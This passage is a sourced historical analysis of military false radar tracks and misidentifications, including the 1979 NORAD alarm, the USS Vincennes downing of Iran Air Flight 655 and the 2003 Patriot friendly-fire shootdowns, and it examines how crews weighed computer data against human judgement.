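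Radar officers later suggested that the contacts were echoes from Amchitka, another island about 110 miles away, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had made it appear about a tenth of that distance from the ships. This theory also explains why the target moved as an enemy squadron might have. The direction to a distant landmark hardly changes as a ship sails, so if the radar shows the landmark as close by, it appears to keep pace with the ship. For the battleship New Mexico, the calculation gives a target moving roughly parallel to the American ships and slightly slower than them.

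The theory fits the evidence, but nobody confirmed it. Pacific Wrecks, a website on the Pacific war, lists the cause as unknown and mentions weather or migrating petrels as possibilities. If the cause was birds, this was a misidentification rather than a spurious track.

The crews also had reason to expect ships. Three days earlier a patrol aircraft had made radar contact with seven unidentified vessels about 200 miles southwest of Attu, an island further along the chain. The Kiska firing wasted shells but did no other harm, and Rear Admiral Robert Giffen, who commanded one of the groups, called it the most realistic battle exercise he had ever experienced. American destroyer crews were also expecting an attack when they fired at doubtful radar contacts in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964.

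### The Patriot "kill" over Dhahran

A Patriot battery defending the airport at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, made a similar mistake at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. According to an Army history quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day*, the crew received an alert at about 4:30 a.m., with a signal to put on gas masks and chemical warfare suits. The battery fired two missiles, which climbed, manoeuvred and "apparently engaged their target". The Army credited it with the first interception of a ballistic missile in combat.

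Iraq had not fired a missile at Dhahran. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* dates the first real attack on the area to 9:43 p.m. on 20 January, two days after Patriot units there began reacting to false targets. The Army history dates the Patriot launch to 17 January, and the Pentagon dates it to the 18th. Most reports did not identify the mistake until after the war.

Other evidence seemed to confirm the interception at the time. One Army unit reported seeing a Scud, the type of missile Iraq was using, heading south. Three powerful explosions occurred over the air base. According to a report from the time, three missiles were fired at Dhahran, of which one was intercepted and another hit nearby Khobar, where American troops were living. Soldiers searched for chemical agents and found none. One chronology attributes the explosions to a friendly aircraft that dropped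 unused bombs in a disposal area. Pentagon researchers found only one record from the time that correctly called the reports erroneous.

There may have been other firings at nothing that night. The Los Angeles Times' *Patriots Apparently Doing Flawlessly but Saudis Silent* cites a British officer who heard at an intelligence briefing about two more interceptions at a Gulf port around the same time. The Pentagon's dates make it very doubtful that there was anything to intercept.

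The evidence that no missile was coming is strong, because the Pentagon was correcting its own forces' claim of success. It is less clear what the crew saw on their screens, and why. The Army changed Patriot's software during the war, partly to reduce false targets. The problem continued if Hawley is right that a false missile track led to a fatal Patriot launch in April 2003.

### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri

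On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles away. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of material that ships use as a decoy against radar-guided missiles. The Jarrett's Phalanx gun, which was in automatic mode, fired a quick burst at the cloud, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

The Missouri's former executive officer, the second in command, estimated that four rounds struck the ship, according to the Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*. All but one bounced off and left dents, and the other went through thin metal and a guest berth. Nobody was hurt.

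In that account, the gun fired during a real attack, in which Iraq launched a Silkworm anti-ship missile and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the firing in a second alarm later the same day. In this version, the Gloucester had already left, and another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke ashore and warned of a probable missile. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The Missouri released chaff against the supposed missile, and the Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff.

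The sources behind these versions are fairly thin. The Department of Defense cites an interview with the executive officer in 1998 and a press release from August 1991. The War Zone mentions a Navy statement that the Missouri suffered only "superficial damage". The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* confirms that the Missouri also used chaff against the real Silkworm, so someone could easily have merged the two alarms. The War Zone's version gives a more detailed sequence and explains why the Jarrett did not fire in the morning, when the Silkworm was outside its gun's range, but the evidence does not settle the timing.

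In both versions, the gun was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. The gun's track was not strictly false, since chaff is real material, but the gun wrongly treated the cloud as a target. The Pentagon calls this a malfunction, while The War Zone describes the gun as simply locking on to the cloud and firing. If The War Zone's version is right, the first mistake was made by sailors who saw smoke, inferred a missile and released the chaff as a precaution.

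### The NORAD alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, the displays at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) showed a mass missile attack on the United States because its computers had put test data for a simulated attack on the live warning display. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, was responsible for warning of such attacks and controlled the two countries' air-defence aircraft.

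*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Jimmy Carter of a false missile warning. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. Fighters took off to defend American airspace, and so did the airborne command post, an aircraft from which the president could direct a war.

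Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies that made them doubt the attack was real. The warning satellites were working normally but had detected none of the launches shown on the display, and the radars had detected no missiles. Senior officers held an emergency conference and judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured from the appearance of the test data until NORAD was confident that no attack was under way.

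Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any American nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, says that missile crews went to their highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown's memo is the better source because it was a classified report to the president, written the same month, although Brown was defending a system he was responsible for.

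The later account may include details from a different alarm. In June 1980 a faulty component in a NORAD communications computer twice produced messages that indicated a mass attack. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) recorded that some Strategic Air Command crews had started their engines after the second alarm, on 6 June.

In 1979, software that was testing NORAD's computers with a simulated attack somehow transferred its data to the regular display. Press reports said that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls that story a distortion in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, its collection of declassified documents on the false warnings. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that after months of investigation his staff still could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer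 or both had caused it.

NORAD responded by moving its testing to a separate site, built for $16 million, which kept simulated attacks off the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. After the 1980 alarms, NORAD also added checks that outgoing messages matched the data behind them, and a display that showed its command post what NORAD was sending to others.

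Brown called the outcome reassuring because the design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes", while GAO's auditors wrote that the false warnings of these years had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be true, since the checks worked quickly inside the American command, but reports of the 1979 incident alarmed the Soviet leadership, which complained to Washington of the "extreme danger" of false warnings.

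### What stopped each error

The NORAD staff caught their mistake because they had evidence that did not depend on the faulty display. A U.S. Senate committee report explained that the warning system used satellites that detected the heat of a missile's motor and radars that tracked the missile itself. The other command centres had at first received the same false picture as NORAD, a common-cause error, so the agreement between their screens did not confirm it. But those centres also received some information directly from the sensors, which contradicted the picture. They had a few minutes to ask questions, and Brown's account does not suggest that anyone was about to order a nuclear response.

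At Dhahran, too, there was evidence against an attack. The Pentagon notes that the Patriot reactions began without any warning from national surveillance, and according to the Army history, the battery fired without a cue from satellites. The lack of satellite detections had helped persuade officers at NORAD that the attack there was false, but it did not prevent the launch at Dhahran. The published accounts do not show whether the crew knew that the satellites had detected nothing. With a missile apparently already in the air, they would have had little time to find out, and people might have died if the crew had waited for confirmation and the missile had been real.

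Off Kiska, the crews had signs during the night that something was wrong. They could not see a target even with star shells, and nobody returned their fire, but they kept shooting for 45 minutes, and only daylight confirmed the mistake. The Jarrett's burst was short, and neither account describes anyone intervening to stop it. The Syrian military corrected its story within hours, but the missiles had already been fired, and nobody has published why the crews stopped. The chase off Cuba ended only because the people who had created the false target switched it off. Poteat does not suggest that the defenders had begun to doubt it.

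Human observers seemed to confirm some false radar contacts. A Cuban pilot reported seeing an aircraft that was not there, lookouts off Kiska reported enemy flares, and soldiers near Dhahran reported a Scud. They all probably knew that an attack was supposed to be under way, and those at Kiska and Dhahran could have misread real flashes or explosions. The radar alarm may have shaped what the observers thought they saw, so their reports were not necessarily independent confirmation.

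This also makes it difficult to tell how often defences fire at nothing. A crew that fires at a false track and sees an explosion may record a success, and the record will stand unless someone later compares it with the enemy's launches. The Patriot battery at Dhahran was credited with its "kill" until after the war. Two decades later, Arms Control Wonk found a missile-defence advocacy group still celebrating the anniversary of the "kill".

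## How USS Vincennes misidentified Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The target was real, unlike the ghost off Cuba, and the ship's Aegis radar measured its position, height and speed correctly. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. In the last half-minute some of them also reported that it was descending towards the ship, when it was climbing.

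The case is unusually well documented because the Aegis computers recorded their data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, had a naval laboratory reconstruct the radar picture and most of the operators' button presses. His findings, with his superiors' comments, are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The times below are from his findings and are in UTC.

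The laboratory could not recover what the captain and the officers beside him had selected on their own consoles. Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that nobody recorded the ship's internal voice circuits either. Much of the later argument is about whether people said certain things on those circuits.

### A gunfight under an airway

In 1988 Iran and Iraq were at war and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where American warships were escorting tankers. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, new rules of engagement stressed that captains did not have to wait to be fired on before firing.

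Civil and military aircraft shared the airport at Bandar Abbas. Iranian F-4 fighters had flown from there during a battle with the U.S. Navy in April 1988, and in late June Iran moved at least one F-14 there. American intelligence warned ships to expect trouble over the 4 July weekend. The task force had a standing instruction to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An airliner leaving Bandar Abbas was therefore presumed to be an enemy until someone found a reason to change the label.

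On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. At 06:15 the Vincennes's helicopter reported that one of the gunboats had fired at it. In *The Fog of War*, a U.S. Navy history of the incident, Cox (2018) thinks the burst was probably a warning. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery chased the gunboats and opened fire on them at 06:43. The chase took the Vincennes into Iranian territorial waters. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters soon afterwards that the ship had been in international waters, but later admitted this was wrong.

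Flight 655 was due to leave at 06:20 but took off at 06:47, four minutes into the gunfight, on a route that passed almost directly over the fighting. The control tower had not warned the pilot.

### Seven minutes

**06:47.** The Vincennes's radar picked up the aircraft 47 nautical miles (87 km) away, just above the runway. The computer started a track, number 4474, and an operator gave it the standard hostile label. The radar operators could not tell an Airbus from a fighter by the size of the echo. The aircraft's IFF equipment was sending an ordinary civilian reply, which the ship received correctly throughout. Military aircraft can send the same reply, so it did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner.

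**06:48** USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles to the east, was following the same aircraft under its own track number, 4131. The two ships shared tracks over a radio data link. The Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks as one aircraft and replaced the number 4474 with 4131. At about this time, the sailor who supervised identification looked for the flight on the airline schedule but missed it, although it was listed. Cox blames the dim light in the combat information centre, confusion over time zones and the flight's late departure.

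**At 06:50**, the same supervisor saw a military IFF reply on a separate indicator beside his main display. The crew associated that reply with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14 to everyone on the circuit. Fogarty concluded that the reply had not come from the airliner. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but the indicator did not follow it and was still sending IFF queries to the area around the airfield. A military aircraft parked there could have replied, and radio signals were carrying unusually far that day. Nobody could confirm which aircraft had replied. The main Aegis system never recorded a military reply from the airliner.

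Several crew members also believed they had heard reports of F-14s from the ship's signals intelligence room, but the man on duty there denied reporting any. Another sailor typed "F-14" next to the track on the large screen that the captain and his advisers were watching.

Meanwhile, a shell jammed in the forward gun during the gunfight, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. It heeled so far that books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

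At 06:51, Captain Will Rogers's main adviser on air defence told the task force commander in Bahrain that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, but told the ship to warn it first. He had no usable live picture of his own and could not check the identification. On the Vincennes, one officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

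**At 06:52**, the aircraft came within 20 miles of the ship. Rogers held his fire, partly because the ship had detected no radar transmissions of the kind a fighter would emit. The radio warnings continued. Fogarty counts nine in all and Cox ten, mostly on a military distress frequency and none on air traffic control frequencies. Some called the aircraft an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", and Fogarty thought even the others did not make clear which aircraft was being warned. The pilot was busy climbing and talking to controllers, and was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency.

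At 06:53, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the petty officer who coordinated track information began calling out that it was losing height. He kept repeating this as it came closer, and was eventually shouting. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without looking at the display in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft's true height.

Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, 8 nautical miles (15 km) away. The airliner's pilot had made a routine position report at around 06:54, saying he was passing 12,000 feet.

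### What the tapes recorded and what the captain heard

Rogers told the inquiry what he had believed when he fired. He was right that the aircraft had come from an airfield that fighters used, was heading for his ship, and did not answer. The computer's record casts doubt on his other beliefs.

| | Recorded by the ship's computers | Reported to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Civilian only, throughout | A military reply associated with F-14s |
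| Height | Climbing steadily to 13,500 feet | Falling, in the final approach |
| Speed | About 380 knots at the end, after a gradual increase | Increasing; the ship's own report later that day gave 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from the centre line | Away from the usual line and turning into an attack position |

The speed report was partly right, since any airliner accelerates as it climbs, and 380 knots was only slightly above an Airbus's normal climbing speed. The aircraft was also away from the centre line of the airway, but this meant little. Rogers had noticed that airliners usually kept close to the centre line, and he took the difference as a bad sign.

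Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought neither error had been decisive. He wrote that the track would still have been "assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, and that an attacker could send a civilian reply as camouflage or send nothing at all, as Iranian fighters had done in April. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command and had ordered the inquiry, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

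Crowe's argument is persuasive about the IFF reply. It also shows that once a crew suspects an enemy of posing as an airliner, a real airliner's signal no longer clears it. The argument is weaker about height, which Fogarty called one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. A captain who had already held his fire at 20 miles for lack of radar evidence might well have hesitated to fire on a target that was climbing.

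Rogers could not easily see the aircraft's height from where he sat. His large screen showed a track's position, course and speed, but could not show its height as it changed. The height appeared on smaller console displays, and Rogers routinely relied on operators who he thought could read them better than he could. He was also mostly watching the gunboats. Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

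### Stress and expectation

Fogarty could not explain from the tapes why people had reported a descent, so he asked a team of Navy medical specialists to examine the crew's behaviour. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that stress and fixation on the task "may have played a major role". The track coordinator had become convinced that he was following an attacking F-14. In Fogarty's view, the coordinator then unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, a process the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment".

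The explanation also accounts for how the error spread. The officer meant to coordinate the ship's air defence was inexperienced, and the petty officer, who seems to have thought him weak, took over much of the role. Others then trusted what the petty officer said. The captain's adviser told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. This is close to the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, because the crew believed each other over a machine that was right.

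Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator might have confused height with range on his display or read out only the falling range, which his listeners then mistook for height.

Rogers never accepted the stress explanation. In his memoir, as quoted by Roberts, he says he asked the medical team how five people at five consoles could all have seen something the tapes contradicted. According to the reply he prints, it was "highly implausible" that so many operators, most of them experienced, would make the same perceptual mistake. Five psychologists who testified to Congress that October disagreed and blamed predictable failures of judgement under stress. They had read the official report but, Roberts notes, had not visited the ship as the medical team had.

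The crew could hear one another on shared voice circuits, and Crowe doubted that the five who reported a descent had reached that conclusion independently. One sailor who remembered the aircraft dropping 5,000 to 6,000 feet said that he had heard this from someone else and that his own console did not show height. Several others remembered a height of about 7,800 feet at the time of the engagement. According to the tapes, the aircraft was falling towards the sea when it passed through 7,800 feet, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Fogarty concluded that at least one of these witnesses was remembering the figure from that moment.

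Some of the reported descent was therefore probably hearsay or a memory formed after the shot. But crew members were calling out falling altitudes before Rogers fired, and later memory cannot explain those calls. Stress might explain them, but the evidence for this is mostly that the crew were under great pressure and made a mistake, which does not show that the pressure caused the mistake.

### The other aircraft called 4474

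The rival explanation begins with the change in the airliner's track number at 06:48. The Vincennes had first labelled the airliner 4474, and some of the crew may still have thought of it by that number. Three minutes after the change, the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the data link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the southeast.

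Cox states the rest as fact. In his account, Rogers asked for an update on 4474, and somebody answered that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the American jet, which was descending to its carrier, but everyone thought it described the aircraft approaching the ship.

Dotterway's (1992) master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, made the longest case for this version. She compared the heights, speeds and ranges that witnesses remembered with those on the tapes, and concluded that the results supported Rogers's claim that a second aircraft was involved. In her view, the crew's main failure was not telling the two aircraft apart, and stress mattered less than the investigators had thought. Part of her evidence came from interviews with Rogers, who had an interest in an explanation that spared his crew. Roberts, who supervised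 the thesis, wrote more cautiously in her own paper that we may never know which explanation is right.

Fogarty's timeline supports the theory. It confirms that the number changed and that another ship reused the old one. It also records that at 06:52 one of the Vincennes's operators selected track 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. At least one person on the ship was therefore looking at the wrong aircraft less than three minutes before the launch. Two operators also remembered the approaching aircraft flying at 445 or 450 knots, much closer to the distant jet's 448 than to the airliner's 380.

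Fogarty wrote that no "track crossover problem" had occurred, because the number 4131 had never referred to two aircraft at once. That is true, but it does not rebut the theory that the trouble came from people using the old number. According to Rogers, the investigators heard a briefing on the track numbers, but Roberts found no sign that they had fully worked it into their report.

The theory also has difficulties. The first is that Fogarty's timeline contains no question from the captain about 4474. The tapes would not have recorded a spoken question or anything Rogers selected on his own console, so the question and answer that Cox reports may have happened, but the ship's data cannot confirm them.

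The coordinator cannot simply have been reading the wrong track, because the display showed a selected track's range beside its height. If he had selected the jet, he would have seen a range of about 110 miles. Instead, he was calling out a falling height together with ranges of 11 miles and less, which were right for the airliner. He could have taken the height and range from different places, or repeated a height he had heard on the circuit.

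The timing only partly fits. The computer dropped 4474 forty seconds after the five-second look, no later than about 06:53:45. The coordinator began reporting a descent around then or just after. But other operators remembered hearing or seeing a descent when the aircraft was still 20 to 25 miles away, during the minute when anyone could call up 4474.

The two explanations are compatible. One wrong answer about 4474 could have started the idea that the aircraft was descending, and the crew, who already expected an attack, could have kept repeating it without checking. This is a reconstruction, but it would explain the odd speed, the early reports and the shouting at the end better than either explanation does alone. More than five years after the shootdown, *The Vicennes incident*, a paper on the same question, treated the mix-up of numbers as one possible factor and said that some questions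 about the case might never be fully answered.

Neither theory explains the F-14 label. The crew had settled on that by 06:50, before the number 4474 passed to the other aircraft.

### What USS Sides saw

The frigate Sides was tracking the same aircraft with a less capable radar. Two of its sailors read the civilian IFF reply, saw the aircraft climbing and correctly concluded that it was a regular Iranian airliner. They later said they had told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember being told. By 06:53, people in the frigate's combat information centre were shouting excitedly about a commercial aircraft.

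The captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, had ordered his fire-control radar onto the aircraft, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react. When the aircraft did not react, Carlson decided that it was no danger and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft in the west. He did not tell the Vincennes. According to Cox, Carlson assumed that the cruiser's Aegis radar was giving Rogers a better picture than he had.

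Accounts differ on what Carlson had concluded. Cox writes that he judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner. Fogarty records only that he thought it no threat, because it would not pass close to the Sides and was transmitting no radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and past experience suggested the same. Most of these reasons would also apply to a real F-14. If Fogarty's version is complete, Carlson had decided that his ship was safe without determining what the aircraft was, and had less to pass on than Cox suggests.

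Carlson also had an easier decision, since the aircraft was not flying at his ship. Even so, the Sides is the best evidence against Crowe's view that the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14. Its crew correctly identified the aircraft as civilian from the same civilian reply and climb. They had heard the Vincennes crew call it an F-14, and at 06:53 they broadcast a warning to the airliner. But their identification never reached the Vincennes, which by then had tactical command of the Sides.

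### Who fired

The crew fired on Flight 655 manually. No automatic mode launched the missiles, and none of the ship's automatic alerts had gone off. Only the captain and his tactical action officer had the authority to release weapons. After Rogers decided to fire, the inexperienced air-defence coordinator repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and the computer kept prompting him to select a weapon. Another operator requested a guidance radar more than twenty times before the system accepted the request.

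Bode and Watts nevertheless cite the shootdown, among other failures, to argue that human control over air defences has lost much of its meaning. It supports their point that operators lack time to deliberate, since Rogers had only a few minutes in the middle of a gunfight. But it is a poor example of their other claim, that automation has turned operators into passive supervisors. The Vincennes crew were busy, talkative and in charge, and would have done better to defer to their computer.

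The track was real. The crew attributed accurate data from one aircraft to another, and may have done so twice, first with the IFF reply and then with the number 4474. Once they expected an attack, a correct display nearby did not change their minds. A crew in that state might believe an outsider's false signal just as readily, but that is not what happened on the Vincennes.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

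A radar fault may have contributed to a similar disaster on 8 January 2020. Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737, minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. Iran denied responsibility for three days and then blamed human error.

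Iran's civil aviation investigators wrote in their final report in 2021 that the crew of a mobile missile unit had failed to realign it properly after moving it. The unit's north reference was therefore wrong, and an airliner flying away from the airport seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator took it for a hostile target, could not get a message through to his commanders and fired without their permission.

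Ukraine and Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents on the flight, rejected this explanation as inadequate. A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but criticised Iran for leaving out the decisions that had put a misaligned and poorly supervised unit next to a working airport while the airspace was still open. The misalignment also explains only part of the mistake, because it would have given the aircraft a false direction but would not have hidden its steady climb. Other airliners had left the same airport that morning without being fired on.

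If the Iranian account is right, the operator had worse information than Rogers, because his equipment gave him the wrong heading for a real aircraft. But the evidence for the misalignment comes from Iran, whose forces fired, and no outside investigator has had the access to the unit and its crew that Fogarty had to the Vincennes.

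## Automatic fire and a false missile track in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

The crew of USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that their computer had tracked correctly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, the computers of American Patriot batteries showed incoming missiles where there were none, and crews who had learned to trust the computers fired. Patriot missiles destroyed a British jet on 23 March and an American one on 2 April, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft.

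The second shootdown is more directly relevant to the danger of false data, because a false track may have led to a pilot's death. According to Hawley, the battery was trying to stop a missile that did not exist.

### Warnings before the war

Patriot batteries had fired at false targets before 2003. The Department of Defense counted 20 such targets in the first week of the 1991 air campaign, including the supposed Scud over Dhahran. The batteries fired 22 missiles at them according to one report and 24 according to another. At that stage, computers controlled when the batteries fired, without input from the soldiers. The units then switched to a manual mode while engineers changed the software and equipment, and the department's researchers found no sign that a Patriot had engaged a false target after 23 January.

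Hawley heard anecdotes about close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but no Patriot hit one. The Army was proud of the system and kept relying on its automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a working paper that argued for caution, but the officials he tried to persuade ignored it. Over the next decade the Army cut Patriot crews' training and gave the job to less experienced soldiers. A technical specialist on the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

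Tests had also shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks, as Hawley (2007) recounts in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a history of the Army's efforts to fit the weapon to its soldiers. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and trainers did not teach crews about it. Crews learned instead to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question".

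More warnings came in the weeks before the invasion. Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, describes them in *Blue On Blue*. Soldiers in the command post were once watching what looked like a ballistic missile coming from Iraq when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the screens showed missiles where there was nothing. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon, whose trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for the crews to practise on.

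A battery in Jordan had already had the same problem, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. The U.S. Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) confirms that Patriot units around the region did not tell one another about such anomalies. The crews therefore went to war knowing that some of the missiles on their screens were false, but with no reliable way to tell which. One soldier in the battery that shot down the first real Iraqi missile, on 20 March, told the reporters of wondering at first whether it was real.

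### The British Tornado

In this war, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and the first shootdown happened under that rule.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired. The Patriot missile killed both men aboard the Tornado, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

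The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the long chain of causes that an RAF board of inquiry found. Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because its programmers had allowed for the many types on sale worldwide and not just the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's flight happened to fit it. The aircraft's IFF had developed a fault, probably a loss of power, that gave the aircrew no warning. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

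The battery was also working largely alone. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the sky would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

Early published accounts suggested that the dead airmen had failed to switch on their IFF, and Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) passed on a report that their jet had missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. The board concluded that the navigator had not turned off the IFF and that the crew had followed the published speeds and heights. In the American investigation, U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the mistake to the IFF failure and found that the battery had fired in "perceived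 self-defense" and within its rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The RAF board says the soldiers had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The two may have measured from different points, but the difference matters because a crew can query a neighbouring unit in a minute and probably cannot in ten seconds. The board had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's own data recorder, so its figure is probably more reliable. It also found that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have saved the aircraft, but the crew had been trained not to wait.

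According to the board, the soldiers launched the missile themselves. They misidentified a real aircraft because they accepted its incorrect label.

### The F-16 that fired first

A day later, on 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. No other anti-radiation missile is known from these accounts to have hit a Patriot battery.

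Government Executive adds that the crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the system had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the controls to stop a launch. The article cites no source, and the other published accounts do not mention these details. None of the accounts explains why the battery had not fired.

The pilot had also erred, mistaking the battery for an Iraqi one. By then aircrews had good reason to fear Patriot. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on pilots who dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called AWACS aircraft in alarm to get a Patriot radar to stop tracking them. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot who died in the next incident, had written to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

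### The order to get ready

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, some Patriot commanders wanted to check each target again before firing. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

Just after midnight on 2 April, White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Intelligence officers had warned the Patriot crews to expect missiles with chemical warheads in that area. A ballistic missile track appeared on the crews' screens. Riggs, who had left the unit by then and relied on unnamed Army sources, reports that the system predicted the missile would hit the position of one battery, Echo. Several batteries seemed to be tracking it, and it did not resemble the false tracks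 the crews had seen before.

In the battalion's command post, the tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Only standby status had kept them from firing, and the order ended it. The first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

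In his account, there was no ballistic missile, and interference affecting the radars had produced a false track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it. Its seeker searched for a missile where the computer had predicted one and detected White's F/A-18, which was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time".

Echo's screens showed that the target had been destroyed, and the soldiers were euphoric, according to Riggs. They did not know that they had killed an American pilot. The system had recorded a success against a nonexistent missile, as it had at Dhahran in 1991.

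The standby measure failed because returning a launcher to ready made it able to fire and, in automatic mode, also authorised it to fire. The commanders had added a human decision to an automatic process, but an officer could authorise fire without realising it.

About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screens also began to show the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that the battery had orders to launch, but its officers waited to check the flight data more closely and never fired. They were further from the front and had more time. The next day, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

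In both cases people overrode a computer error. Alpha's officers had time to check, and Echo's had just learned to doubt what they saw. Echo's restraint was also risky, because the crews were there to stop real missiles and one of the fifteen might have been real.

### The official account of the F/A-18

Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its findings and released only a summary. The summary differs from Hawley's account on what the crews were tracking and what the command post ordered.

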